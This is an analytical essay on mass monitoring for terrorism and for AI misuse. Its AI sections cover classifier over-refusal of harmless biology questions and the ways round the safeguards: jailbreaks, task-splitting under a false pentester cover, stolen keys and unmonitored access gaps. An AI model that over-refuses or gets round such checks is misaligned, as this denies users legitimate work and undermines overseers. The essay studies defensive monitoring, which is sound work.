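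MI5 had about 3,000 active suspects at the time and more than 20,000 former ones. Three attackers among 23,000 people is about one in 7,700, more than a thousand times the rate in the British population, so the files did contain valuable information. The true rate of plotting was higher, because these figures leave out plotters whom the police stopped. But MI5 could not closely watch everyone in the files. If following one person around the clock took 20 officers, following all 23,000 would have taken 460,000, more than three times the number of police officers in England and Wales.

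Before the Manchester bombing, MI5 had difficulty deciding whom to watch. In the months before the attack, it twice received intelligence about the bomber, Salman Abedi. Staff thought the intelligence concerned innocent activity or ordinary crime, but in hindsight it was highly relevant to the attack. A computerised search of closed cases had also identified Abedi as one of a small number of former suspects who should be looked at again. Officials had arranged to discuss these cases on 31 May, nine days after the date on which he killed 22 people.

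Anderson thought it conceivable that better luck would have averted the Manchester attack, but did not claim it was likely. In 2023 a public inquiry that heard secret evidence went further, finding that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity, partly because an officer had been slow to write up one piece of intelligence.

Hindsight makes such mistakes look more obvious than they were. Investigators now know which clue mattered, but at the time it was one of thousands, most of which led nowhere. Even mass shooters' warning signs are often common. CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026) lists depression, withdrawal and agitation among them, and most people with these symptoms will never attack anyone. Relatives or teachers may recognise a worrying change in someone they know, but a program that flagged everyone with the same symptoms would be nearly useless.

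More data would therefore have helped in 2017 only if it had made it easier for MI5 to choose whom to investigate. Scanning the communications of all of Britain's 66 million residents with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have added about 66,000 innocent people to the 23,000 already in the files. More information about those 23,000, such as a sudden change in travel or purchases, might have helped MI5 choose among them. A search of this kind picked out Abedi, but the response was too slow. Wider monitoring could in principle have found the attackers who were not in MI5's files, but MI5 would have had to distinguish them from everyone else who was flagged.

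### Aum Shinrikyo

Biological and chemical attacks outside war are rare. Strom and colleagues found that only seven of their 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one of the seven was the American anthrax letters of 2001. Most of the evidence therefore comes from two cases, those letters and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which are too few to show how often monitoring would work.

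Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. Between 1990 and 1995 it made several attempts at biological attacks, none of which is known to have hurt anyone, and it also used nerve agents. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 and injuring thousands. (Both totals include victims who died years later.)

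There had been signs of danger for years. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer preparing a case against Aum, disappeared with his wife and baby son. Members of the group had murdered all three. An Aum badge lay in the family's home, but the police did not pursue the group seriously. In the summer of 1993 scores of people complained about a foul smell from an Aum building in Tokyo. Local officials visited, but the group would not let them inspect the building, so they took samples from outside. Scientists showed only years later that the group had been trying to spread anthrax.

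After the Matsumoto attack, the police focused on a local man who had reported it and whose wife was among the worst injured. The following month, villagers near Aum's compound by Mount Fuji complained of fumes. Police took soil from the area and by November had found chemical traces of sarin in it. A national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police planned a large raid for 22 March, but the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, learned of it and ordered the subway attack to disrupt it.

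Neighbours, local officials, police and newspaper readers had some evidence against Aum before the subway attack. The police were slow to act partly because Japanese law gave religious organisations strong protection and officers feared accusations of persecution. Responsibility was also divided among regional police forces, and making sarin was not yet a crime in itself. Scanning the whole population's telephone calls would have solved none of these problems. Requiring chemical suppliers to report unusual orders might have helped more, because the group bought large quantities of chemicals through front companies. Someone would still have had to investigate the reports.

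The biological attempts weaken the case for relying on tips. In 1993, neighbours could smell that something was wrong, but neither they nor officials had reason to suspect a biological weapon. The attack failed because of Aum's own mistakes. If the group had been more competent, the first clear sign might have been patients in hospital. Knowing earlier what its scientists were working on could have made a great difference, but the authorities could have sought that information by investigating Aum, which was already notorious, without monitoring everyone in Japan.

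### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, an innocent scientist who later received a $5.8 million settlement. In 2008 prosecutors concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself before they could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

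If Ivins was guilty, several people had seen signs that he was dangerous. He had written to a former colleague about his paranoid thoughts. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The counsellor alerted a psychiatrist and the local police, but the police said they could do nothing without the woman's full name or address. The laboratory's door records also showed that he had spent unusually long hours there alone at night shortly before the letters were posted, but nobody was checking them for this.

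A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his medical records with a court's permission. It concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from working with dangerous agents, and that the army could have discovered this by following up the information available to it. If the panel was right, better supervision of the laboratory's own staff could have prevented the attack.

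Wider monitoring would probably have revealed little about the anthrax plot. An anthrax specialist working alone would have had no need to look up how to handle anthrax and no accomplices to call. After the attacks, the US Postal Service began photographing the outside of every item of mail, a form of mass metadata collection. These images can help investigators trace a letter and might stop an attacker from sending more. But they don't show what is inside, and the anthrax letters carried either a false return address or none.

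The base rate is much higher when monitoring covers only people with access to dangerous agents. If 10,000 Americans had such access in 2001 and one of them was the killer, the rate was one in 10,000, compared with one in 285 million for the whole country. Most of the people flagged would still be innocent, because many scientists work late and many people see a psychiatrist. The FBI's years of investigating Hatfill show how much harm an investigation can do even when the list of suspects is short.

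## Monitoring AI conversations for biological weapons work

If Bruce Ivins posted the anthrax letters, he used expertise he already had. AI companies worry more about people who lack that expertise and might get it from a chatbot. In a trial for Anthropic, which makes Claude, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), so the trial did not show that a novice could build a weapon.

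Models have improved since then. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, try to prevent such misuse with several layers of safeguards. Some scan everyone's conversations, so they are a form of mass monitoring.

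### From refusals to trusted access

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is cheap but easy to defeat. Anthropic wrote in February that widely known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, could overcome the refusals of most companies' models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that safeguards did not meaningfully hinder novices working on dual-use biology, which can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. With a model's help, the novices often performed as well as experts.

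The next layer is a classifier, a separate program that reads the user's prompts and the model's answers. It runs while the model is writing and can stop an answer partway through. With Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, the classifier passes the request to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation.

Offline monitoring examines stored conversations. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the company can use a slower and more accurate program. The company can also look at several conversations together. OpenAI runs automated checks across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment.

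Human investigators then look into suspicious accounts and any others that seem to belong to the same people. They can ban the accounts, warn other AI companies or refer the case to the authorities.

Finally, trusted access relaxes the restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. In February, one large life sciences company could let up to 10,000 people use Claude without the biological classifiers, and a few hundred other users had similar exemptions. People with American security clearances had a separate version. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biological research that the company offers only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

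### How well the classifiers work

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as ways to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of each. This largely avoids the shortage of examples that Jonas and Harper thought ruled out predicting terrorism, because a classifier can learn to recognise dangerous answers even if no one has carried out an attack, though it still can't learn what a real plotter's conversations look like.

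Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that reliably works on most dangerous questions in a field. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. No participant got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests.

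A later version was much less obstructive. Its classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests that the model refused, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 24%. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the earlier version, so they should not be combined with the 0.38-point figure.

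In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both the computation needed and the false alarms. Their system reads each answer together with the question that prompted it, and works in two stages, as Kim Taipale had recommended for counterterrorism. The first stage needs very little computation because it uses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. It passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage, which decides whether to block. Because a first-stage alarm doesn't block anything, the designers can let that stage raise many more false alarms.

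| System | Result against attackers | Effect on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours | Many more refusals than later versions |
| 2025 improved version | Refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| 2026 two-stage system | No universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours | 0.05% of traffic flagged |

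A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in every million exchanges. Nearly all the traffic is innocent, so the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%. This is an excellent result, but real plotters are so rare that most flagged users will still be harmless. The sensitivity figures are less certain because they come from tests with hired attackers, who know what they are trying to extract and have a financial reason to report success. A real plotter may ask different questions and will tell nobody if he gets an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

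Even an imperfect classifier could be very effective against someone who needs a lot of help. Suppose a plotter wants answers to 30 questions and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. He would need about 600 attempts, of which about 570 would be blocked. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.05% of ordinary requests, an ordinary user would have to make more than a million requests to be blocked that often. Counting the blocks on each account would therefore give a company much better evidence than any single block.

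This has two problems. A biologist's normal work may trigger the classifier every day, so her false alarms are not independent. And a universal jailbreak would give the plotter all 30 answers with few or no blocks.

### The cost to biologists

The 0.05% figure is for a classifier aimed at a fairly narrow set of dangers. Anthropic used a much broader filter for Claude Fable 5, which it released with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company thought the model could significantly help a malicious user, and chose to restrict biology rather than delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. People asking about their symptoms or laboratory results often got a weaker model instead.

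In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85%. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no matching figure for sensitivity and said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The classifier still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

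Better training can remove some false alarms, such as those about blood tests, without letting more dangerous material through. It helps less when the same information has both beneficial and harmful uses. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes another biosecurity classifier that raised false alarms and missed dangerous cases for this reason. The false alarms concerned proteins that were useful in medicine or research but came from a source that sounded dangerous, and the missed cases were similarly ambiguous. A stricter classifier would catch more of the dangerous cases but also block more of the useful ones.

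Companies strike different balances between refusing harmless questions and missing harmful ones. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) tested models from four companies on 73 harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the sparsest answers and seemed to refuse some questions by mistake. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered very well, but it seemed to miss the context in a second test, which used prompts with subtle signs of harmful intent. This was a small study by one researcher, and it doesn't provide error rates for either company's classifiers.

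A permissive filter matters more as the model behind it improves. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of an OpenAI model with its biological filters turned off. The testers found the model highly capable on all their biology benchmarks. The public's protection therefore depended heavily on the filters, which these tests did not measure.

### Why Anthropic gave offline monitoring lower priority

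Anthropic originally planned to rely on stored conversations as well. Its May 2025 safeguards report listed offline monitoring as one of the company's defences. Anthropic hoped this monitoring would reveal which jailbreaks people were using and how often they discovered new ones. In its February 2026 risk report, however, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized this measure" because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize".

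The company based its case for safety mainly on real-time blocking. It expected that a non-expert would need months and dozens of questions to make a biological weapon. A jailbreak that worked only briefly, or made the model's answers much worse, would therefore be of limited use. The main danger was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online.

Anthropic paid hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they found for its classifiers, and hired firms to search criminal forums for others. More than 100 hackers took part in a typical month. The company had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers since May 2025. Hackers and outside testers had found some privately, and Anthropic admitted that fixing these had taken longer than it had hoped.

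The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputed the assumption about months of questions, arguing that a plotter might be stuck on just one step, so a single good answer could help him a great deal. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about this and said it would be less confident if short conversations turned out to be enough. Real-time blocking would still be the right first defence in that case, since a search the next day would come after the plotter had the answer.

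Anthropic's decision on offline monitoring is important evidence about proposals to store every conversation and search it for plotters. Anthropic concluded that its effort was better spent elsewhere, even though it was better placed for such a search than an intelligence agency would be. It had the content of conversations in one place and could use its own models to read them.

It did not explain in the report what "actionable" meant. The searches may have found very few successful jailbreaks, either because the blocking worked or because the searches missed them. Or they may have produced many ambiguous conversations that staff could not usefully act on, which more storage would not fix. The searches were meant to find jailbreaks, not dangerous people, so they did not directly test searching for plotters. But anyone who proposes such a search should explain what it would find that a real-time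 classifier had missed, and what the company would then do about it.

### A search of 133 million exchanges

An accident later gave Anthropic a reason to search a very large number of old conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the details, which Anthropic had disclosed in its August risk report.

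Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used one of its models to review everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use.

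This search was far more selective than real-time blocking would have been. If the two-stage classifier had flagged 0.05% of the same exchanges, it would have produced about 66,000 flags. The search reduced a large archive to few enough transcripts for a small team to read in a week, which shows how useful stored conversations can be for checking on a known failure.

This result is less reassuring because staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts from testing exercises. Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking weapons help could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, for instance as a safeguards tester. That person's questions would then have been among the 378. If exactly one of those transcripts had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have missed it 92% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few more days. Anthropic could also have compared the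 flagged exercises with a full list of those it had commissioned to get a rough estimate of the search's sensitivity.

The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also said that finding the gap made it more likely that others existed. It changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". thezvi similarly said in the commentary on the August report that people who got past the classifiers might well have found a route the classifiers did not cover, rather than a clever jailbreak. A classifier's measured error rate does not include traffic that never reaches it.

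Anthropic learned of another gap from an outside tip, which is also how many terrorist plots are discovered. In April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. The company cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

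### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the best public evidence of what monitoring finds in practice. It covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence.

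| Case | What the user wanted help with | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funding for research that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the application, but Claude later helped to edit related work |
| 2 | Planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Limited the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A grant application on how some viruses evade the immune system | Allowed it by design |
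| 4 | Designing compounds based on venom, with a stated medical purpose | Mostly allowed it by design |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it by design |

In case 1, a classifier blocked requests in real time for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. Investigators found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. They started from the blocked requests and followed the connections outward, much as analysts do from a suspect's telephone number.

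Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform again through new accounts, and the platform had begun sending other companies' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic continued to ban the accounts it found.

The researcher in case 2 exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models would have blocked the work, so all of it took place on two older or smaller models. In February the company had judged these too limited to need the same protection. It estimated that they mostly gave clerical help, such as analysing data and planning studies. If that is right, the safeguards worked reasonably well even though they did not stop the research, because they left the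 researcher with worse help.

The other three cases are more troubling because the classifiers mostly worked as intended. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons. In case 3, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. In case 4, the researcher was looking for painkillers and other medicines, but the same methods could produce harmful compounds.

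Case 5 had a more obvious warning sign, because the researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about which toxins and proteins the work involved. This could indicate a weapons programme, but the scientist might also have been told to keep the work confidential or been worried about competitors.

Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not claim that any of them intended harm. Intent may be the wrong thing to look for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive science, so even software that detected intent perfectly would not have flagged them.

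The company could still ban the accounts without deciding what the scientists intended. In cases 4 and 5, it banned them for using Claude from countries where it was not available. That rule is much easier to apply, but it would treat a weapons scientist and a cancer researcher in the same country alike.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considered adversarial, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and the rest were ambiguous, although some had notable dual-use potential. Worrying work should have been more common here than among all users, because Anthropic selected this group for its connections.

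None of the five cases involved a novice trying to make a weapon, the danger the classifiers were mainly built to prevent. There may have been no serious attempts, the classifiers may have stopped them early, or someone may have gone undetected. Five cases that the company chose as notable are not enough to show which of these happened.

### Identity checks and data retention

Anthropic concluded that in technical fields like these, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It wants to combine classifiers with checks on who its users are and where they work, and to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access. It also wants to keep enough data to investigate misuse.

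A good argument for checking identities is that a classifier cannot determine from a question about a virus alone whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory. Evidence of the user's employer and past work can help establish that. Trusted access also lets a company block dual-use questions from everyone without it, rather than guess what each person intends.

However, credentials don't prove good intentions. Ivins would have passed any check of his identity and profession. His psychiatric history might have revealed the risk, but few AI companies could or should examine a customer's medical records. In February, Anthropic called it unlikely but "not implausible" that an attacker would gain approval or steal a trusted customer's access, and it planned to keep monitoring trusted users.

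Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Businesses may want this to protect trade secrets or medical records. A real-time classifier can still read the conversation and block an answer, but nobody can review the conversation later, which is part of the argument for retaining data. The platform in case 1 used a zero-retention service to hide content, and its customers continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic could check the 133 million contractor exchanges only because it had kept them.

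Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour this solution. It planned to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, as the American radio station WDBO noted in its coverage of the misuse report. Describing a model as potentially dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and a large company can afford a verification programme more easily than a small competitor can. Anthropic also had reason to appear vigilant when the report came out, because two days earlier one of its researchers had announced his resignation, saying that the company and its rivals were not developing AI responsibly. The company was already interested in data retention before the report. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had completed an internal study in April of how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards.

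But much of the report is embarrassing to Anthropic, which admits that a banned operator returned within days and that its classifiers let through work it now finds worrying. A company that only wanted to look competent would probably have left these out. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, for good reasons that include the scientists' safety. Outsiders therefore still have to take its account on trust, much as they do with Anderson's anonymous British cases.

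The most immediate objection comes from scientists, who lose access to useful tools. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology, describes the problem of withholding hazardous information without "over-censoring beneficial scientific knowledge". In August, Anthropic still limited most biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, while it enrolled the first participants in a trusted access programme developed with the US government. By September, its Life Sciences Verification Program offered vetted professionals the more capable Mythos 5.1. Researchers without a well-known employer may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate, and those in excluded countries may be unable to apply.

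Scientists may also object to a company reading their unpublished work. A grant application can contain years of ideas that competitors would like to see. Anthropic suggested that researchers' accidental disclosures could give governments valuable early information about threats and, in extreme cases, support police action. This goes much further than stopping a chatbot from answering a dangerous question, and the company would in effect be gathering intelligence from its customers' research.

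The fear that officials might one day misuse the telephone records is even more relevant to stored conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. Companies can misuse conversations too. Anthropic reported that some Chinese AI companies had fed their own users' conversations into Claude to help train new models, and that the conversations included names, email addresses and company data. Anthropic presented this as misconduct by its competitors, but it also illustrates a risk of storing conversations.

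A narrower policy would keep only the exchanges that a classifier flags, even for customers with zero data retention. At a flag rate of 0.05%, that would be one exchange in 2,000. The company could then count repeated blocks and investigate cases like the first of the five, while ordinary conversations would still not be kept. This would not help with work that the classifiers allow by design, as in the last three cases, or with another failure like the one that affected the contractors. Keeping every exchange would cover both, but in the published cases it would mainly have given Anthropic more dual-use research to read, without showing what the researchers intended.

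## Monitoring AI use for cyberattacks

Hackers break into computer systems every day, and their victims often find out. This makes monitoring for cyberattacks easier to judge than monitoring for biological weapons, where Anthropic found worrying research but accused nobody of planning an attack. After a break-in, investigators can establish what the monitoring detected, when, and what the hackers had taken by then.

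Monitoring prevents harm if it stops an attack before the victim loses anything. It limits harm if a ban interrupts an attack in progress. Sometimes it only records harm, because the data has already been stolen by the time the company works out what happened. That record can still help the victim shut the intruder out and help others look for the same intruder, but most people expect much more from a system that reads everyone's conversations.

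### The Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a product that lets its model Claude write and run programs. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

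The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They divided the work among many accounts so that each task looked harmless by itself. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. According to CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Anthropic officials said the company relied mostly on monitoring users' behaviour, rather than on safeguards inside the model, to identify hackers.

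Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress more detail that December. In written testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said Anthropic detected the attacks within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of the company's automated systems flagged the activity, and staff began investigating immediately. They spent the next ten days banning accounts as they found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities.

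In examples from Anthropic's report, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to search a database and copy its contents. With Claude doing most of the work, the hackers could have repeated both steps many times in the two weeks before anyone at Anthropic looked at their accounts.

Monitoring therefore cut this campaign short at best. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but those failures should not all be credited to Anthropic. Some targets probably had good defences, and Claude sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. There was also evidence that the hackers had passed their access to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have done more good than the bans.

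Outside experts had two main doubts, one of which was how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, said it was unclear which tasks Claude had speeded up and which the hackers could have done with ordinary tools. Her comments appear in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which also mistakenly said the group had breached at least 30 organisations. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, agreed that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude.

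The other doubt was whether anyone could check Anthropic's account, because the company had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the address of an attacker's server, that other organisations use to find out whether the same group has attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the University of Melbourne's website, contrasted the lack of indicators with an American government warning about Chinese hackers that had included detailed ones. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. That would help the recipients, but everyone else still could not check for the intruders or test Anthropic's account.

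### Russian spies and stolen keys

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes several more hacking operations, and in most of them the attackers had already done a lot of damage.

One was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers used Claude at every stage, and had it revise their tools whenever security products began to detect them. They stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

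Anthropic disrupted the operation, which may have spared later victims, but it did not disclose when it first noticed the hackers or how. In July 2026, Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, an attack on hotel guests. This makes Anthropic's account more credible, but it also means that at least that part of the operation could be discovered without monitoring Claude.

The second case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into another company and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. The thefts were quick, and one went from first access to bulk copying within hours.

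The thieves also stole their victims' AI access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the cost to the customer's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Anthropic said all the stolen keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

A stolen key makes an attacker's activity appear to come from a legitimate business. Monitoring might still detect the attack if a firm that normally used Claude to answer customers' emails started attacking a retailer. The attack would be harder to detect if the firm wrote software, since its ordinary work would look more like hacking. Anthropic's report doesn't explain why this key kept working for three weeks. In another case, a French-speaking political activist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month.

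| Case | What the hackers had done | What monitoring achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Targeted about 30 organisations and breached a handful | Cut the campaign short after up to two weeks |
| Russian espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight | Mostly recorded harm, perhaps sparing later victims |
| Data-theft group | Robbed several companies and used one stolen key for about three weeks | Mostly recorded harm, perhaps sparing later victims |
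| Political activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Mostly recorded harm |

None of these is a clear case of prevention, but we can't conclude from these reports that prevention is rare, or estimate how often it happens. A hacker whose account is closed on the first day leaves no victims, so the case is less likely to be written up.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 are even less informative about hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams, covert propaganda and attempts to approach American officials, but no break-ins. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns. In August the company announced that it had banned accounts belonging to scammers in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

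These reports mostly count "clusters" of banned accounts, without saying how many accounts a cluster contains. OpenAI also rates how far propaganda spread, and it gave the two campaigns in June its lowest rating because hardly anyone responded to them. For scams, its main evidence of harm is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. One group's messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify the figures.

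The company has published a larger count in one case. In September it disclosed a campaign to copy its models' hidden reasoning, presumably to train a competing model. The campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI linked part of it to the Chinese company Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

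OpenAI described hacking cases in October 2025, and some were easier to check than the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed. The accounts in OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported. An email address used to register one account had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) similarly connects Korean-language accounts with activity that the security firm Trellix had described.

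This overlap is good evidence that OpenAI banned real hackers. It is weaker evidence that scanning everyone's conversations was necessary, because OpenAI may have found some of these accounts by searching for details that the security firms had published. A search for a known hacker's email address is much closer to targeted collection than to mass monitoring.

### Missing figures and what an audit would need

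Neither company's threat reports include the number of accounts scanned, the number of alerts, the share of alerts that were wrong, or an estimate of the attacks missed. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate the monitoring's sensitivity, false positive rate or positive predictive value.

American intelligence agencies offered the same kind of evidence in 2013, when they listed 54 events to which NSA surveillance had "contributed". The companies are more candid in one respect, because their reports describe victims whom monitoring failed to protect. But the companies also choose which cases to report, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones. The agencies' claims became much more informative once reviewers with access to the files tested them.

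An auditor of an AI company would need similar access, starting with every confirmed hacking case over a fixed period, including routine ones. For each case, the auditor should see the dates of the first malicious request, the first alert, the first human review and the ban, along with what the victim had lost by then. The auditor would use these dates to tell whether monitoring had prevented harm or only recorded it.

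The auditor should also find out how each investigation began. In the September report, Anthropic said a tip from outside researchers led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. It gave no comparable explanation for the Russian spies or the data thieves. If most cases begin with tips, the company still needs to keep some records, but the argument for scanning everyone is weaker.

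Missed attacks are the hardest to measure. Reading a random sample of accounts would rarely work. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a hacker, a sample of 10,000 would contain no hackers about 90% of the time. A better method is to start with attacks that someone else discovered. Suppose that security firms and victims found 20 operations that had used a company's model, and the company's monitors had already flagged eight of them. The best estimate of the monitors' sensitivity would be 40%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The estimate might also be too high, because hackers careless enough for outsiders to catch are probably easier for the company to catch too.

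Anthropic's own tests provide some evidence that monitoring can miss attacks. In 2026 its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had the transcripts throughout, but the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These were tests rather than customers' conversations, and Anthropic may not have applied the same monitoring to them.

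### Security work that looks like an attack

At the hearing where Graham testified, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding vulnerabilities should raise "an instant flag". This would also flag people who protect computer systems, because they make such requests all the time. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems with permission, so that they can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. A tester and a criminal may use the same software and ask Claude the same questions, and the conversation may contain no reliable evidence of whether the system's owner agreed.

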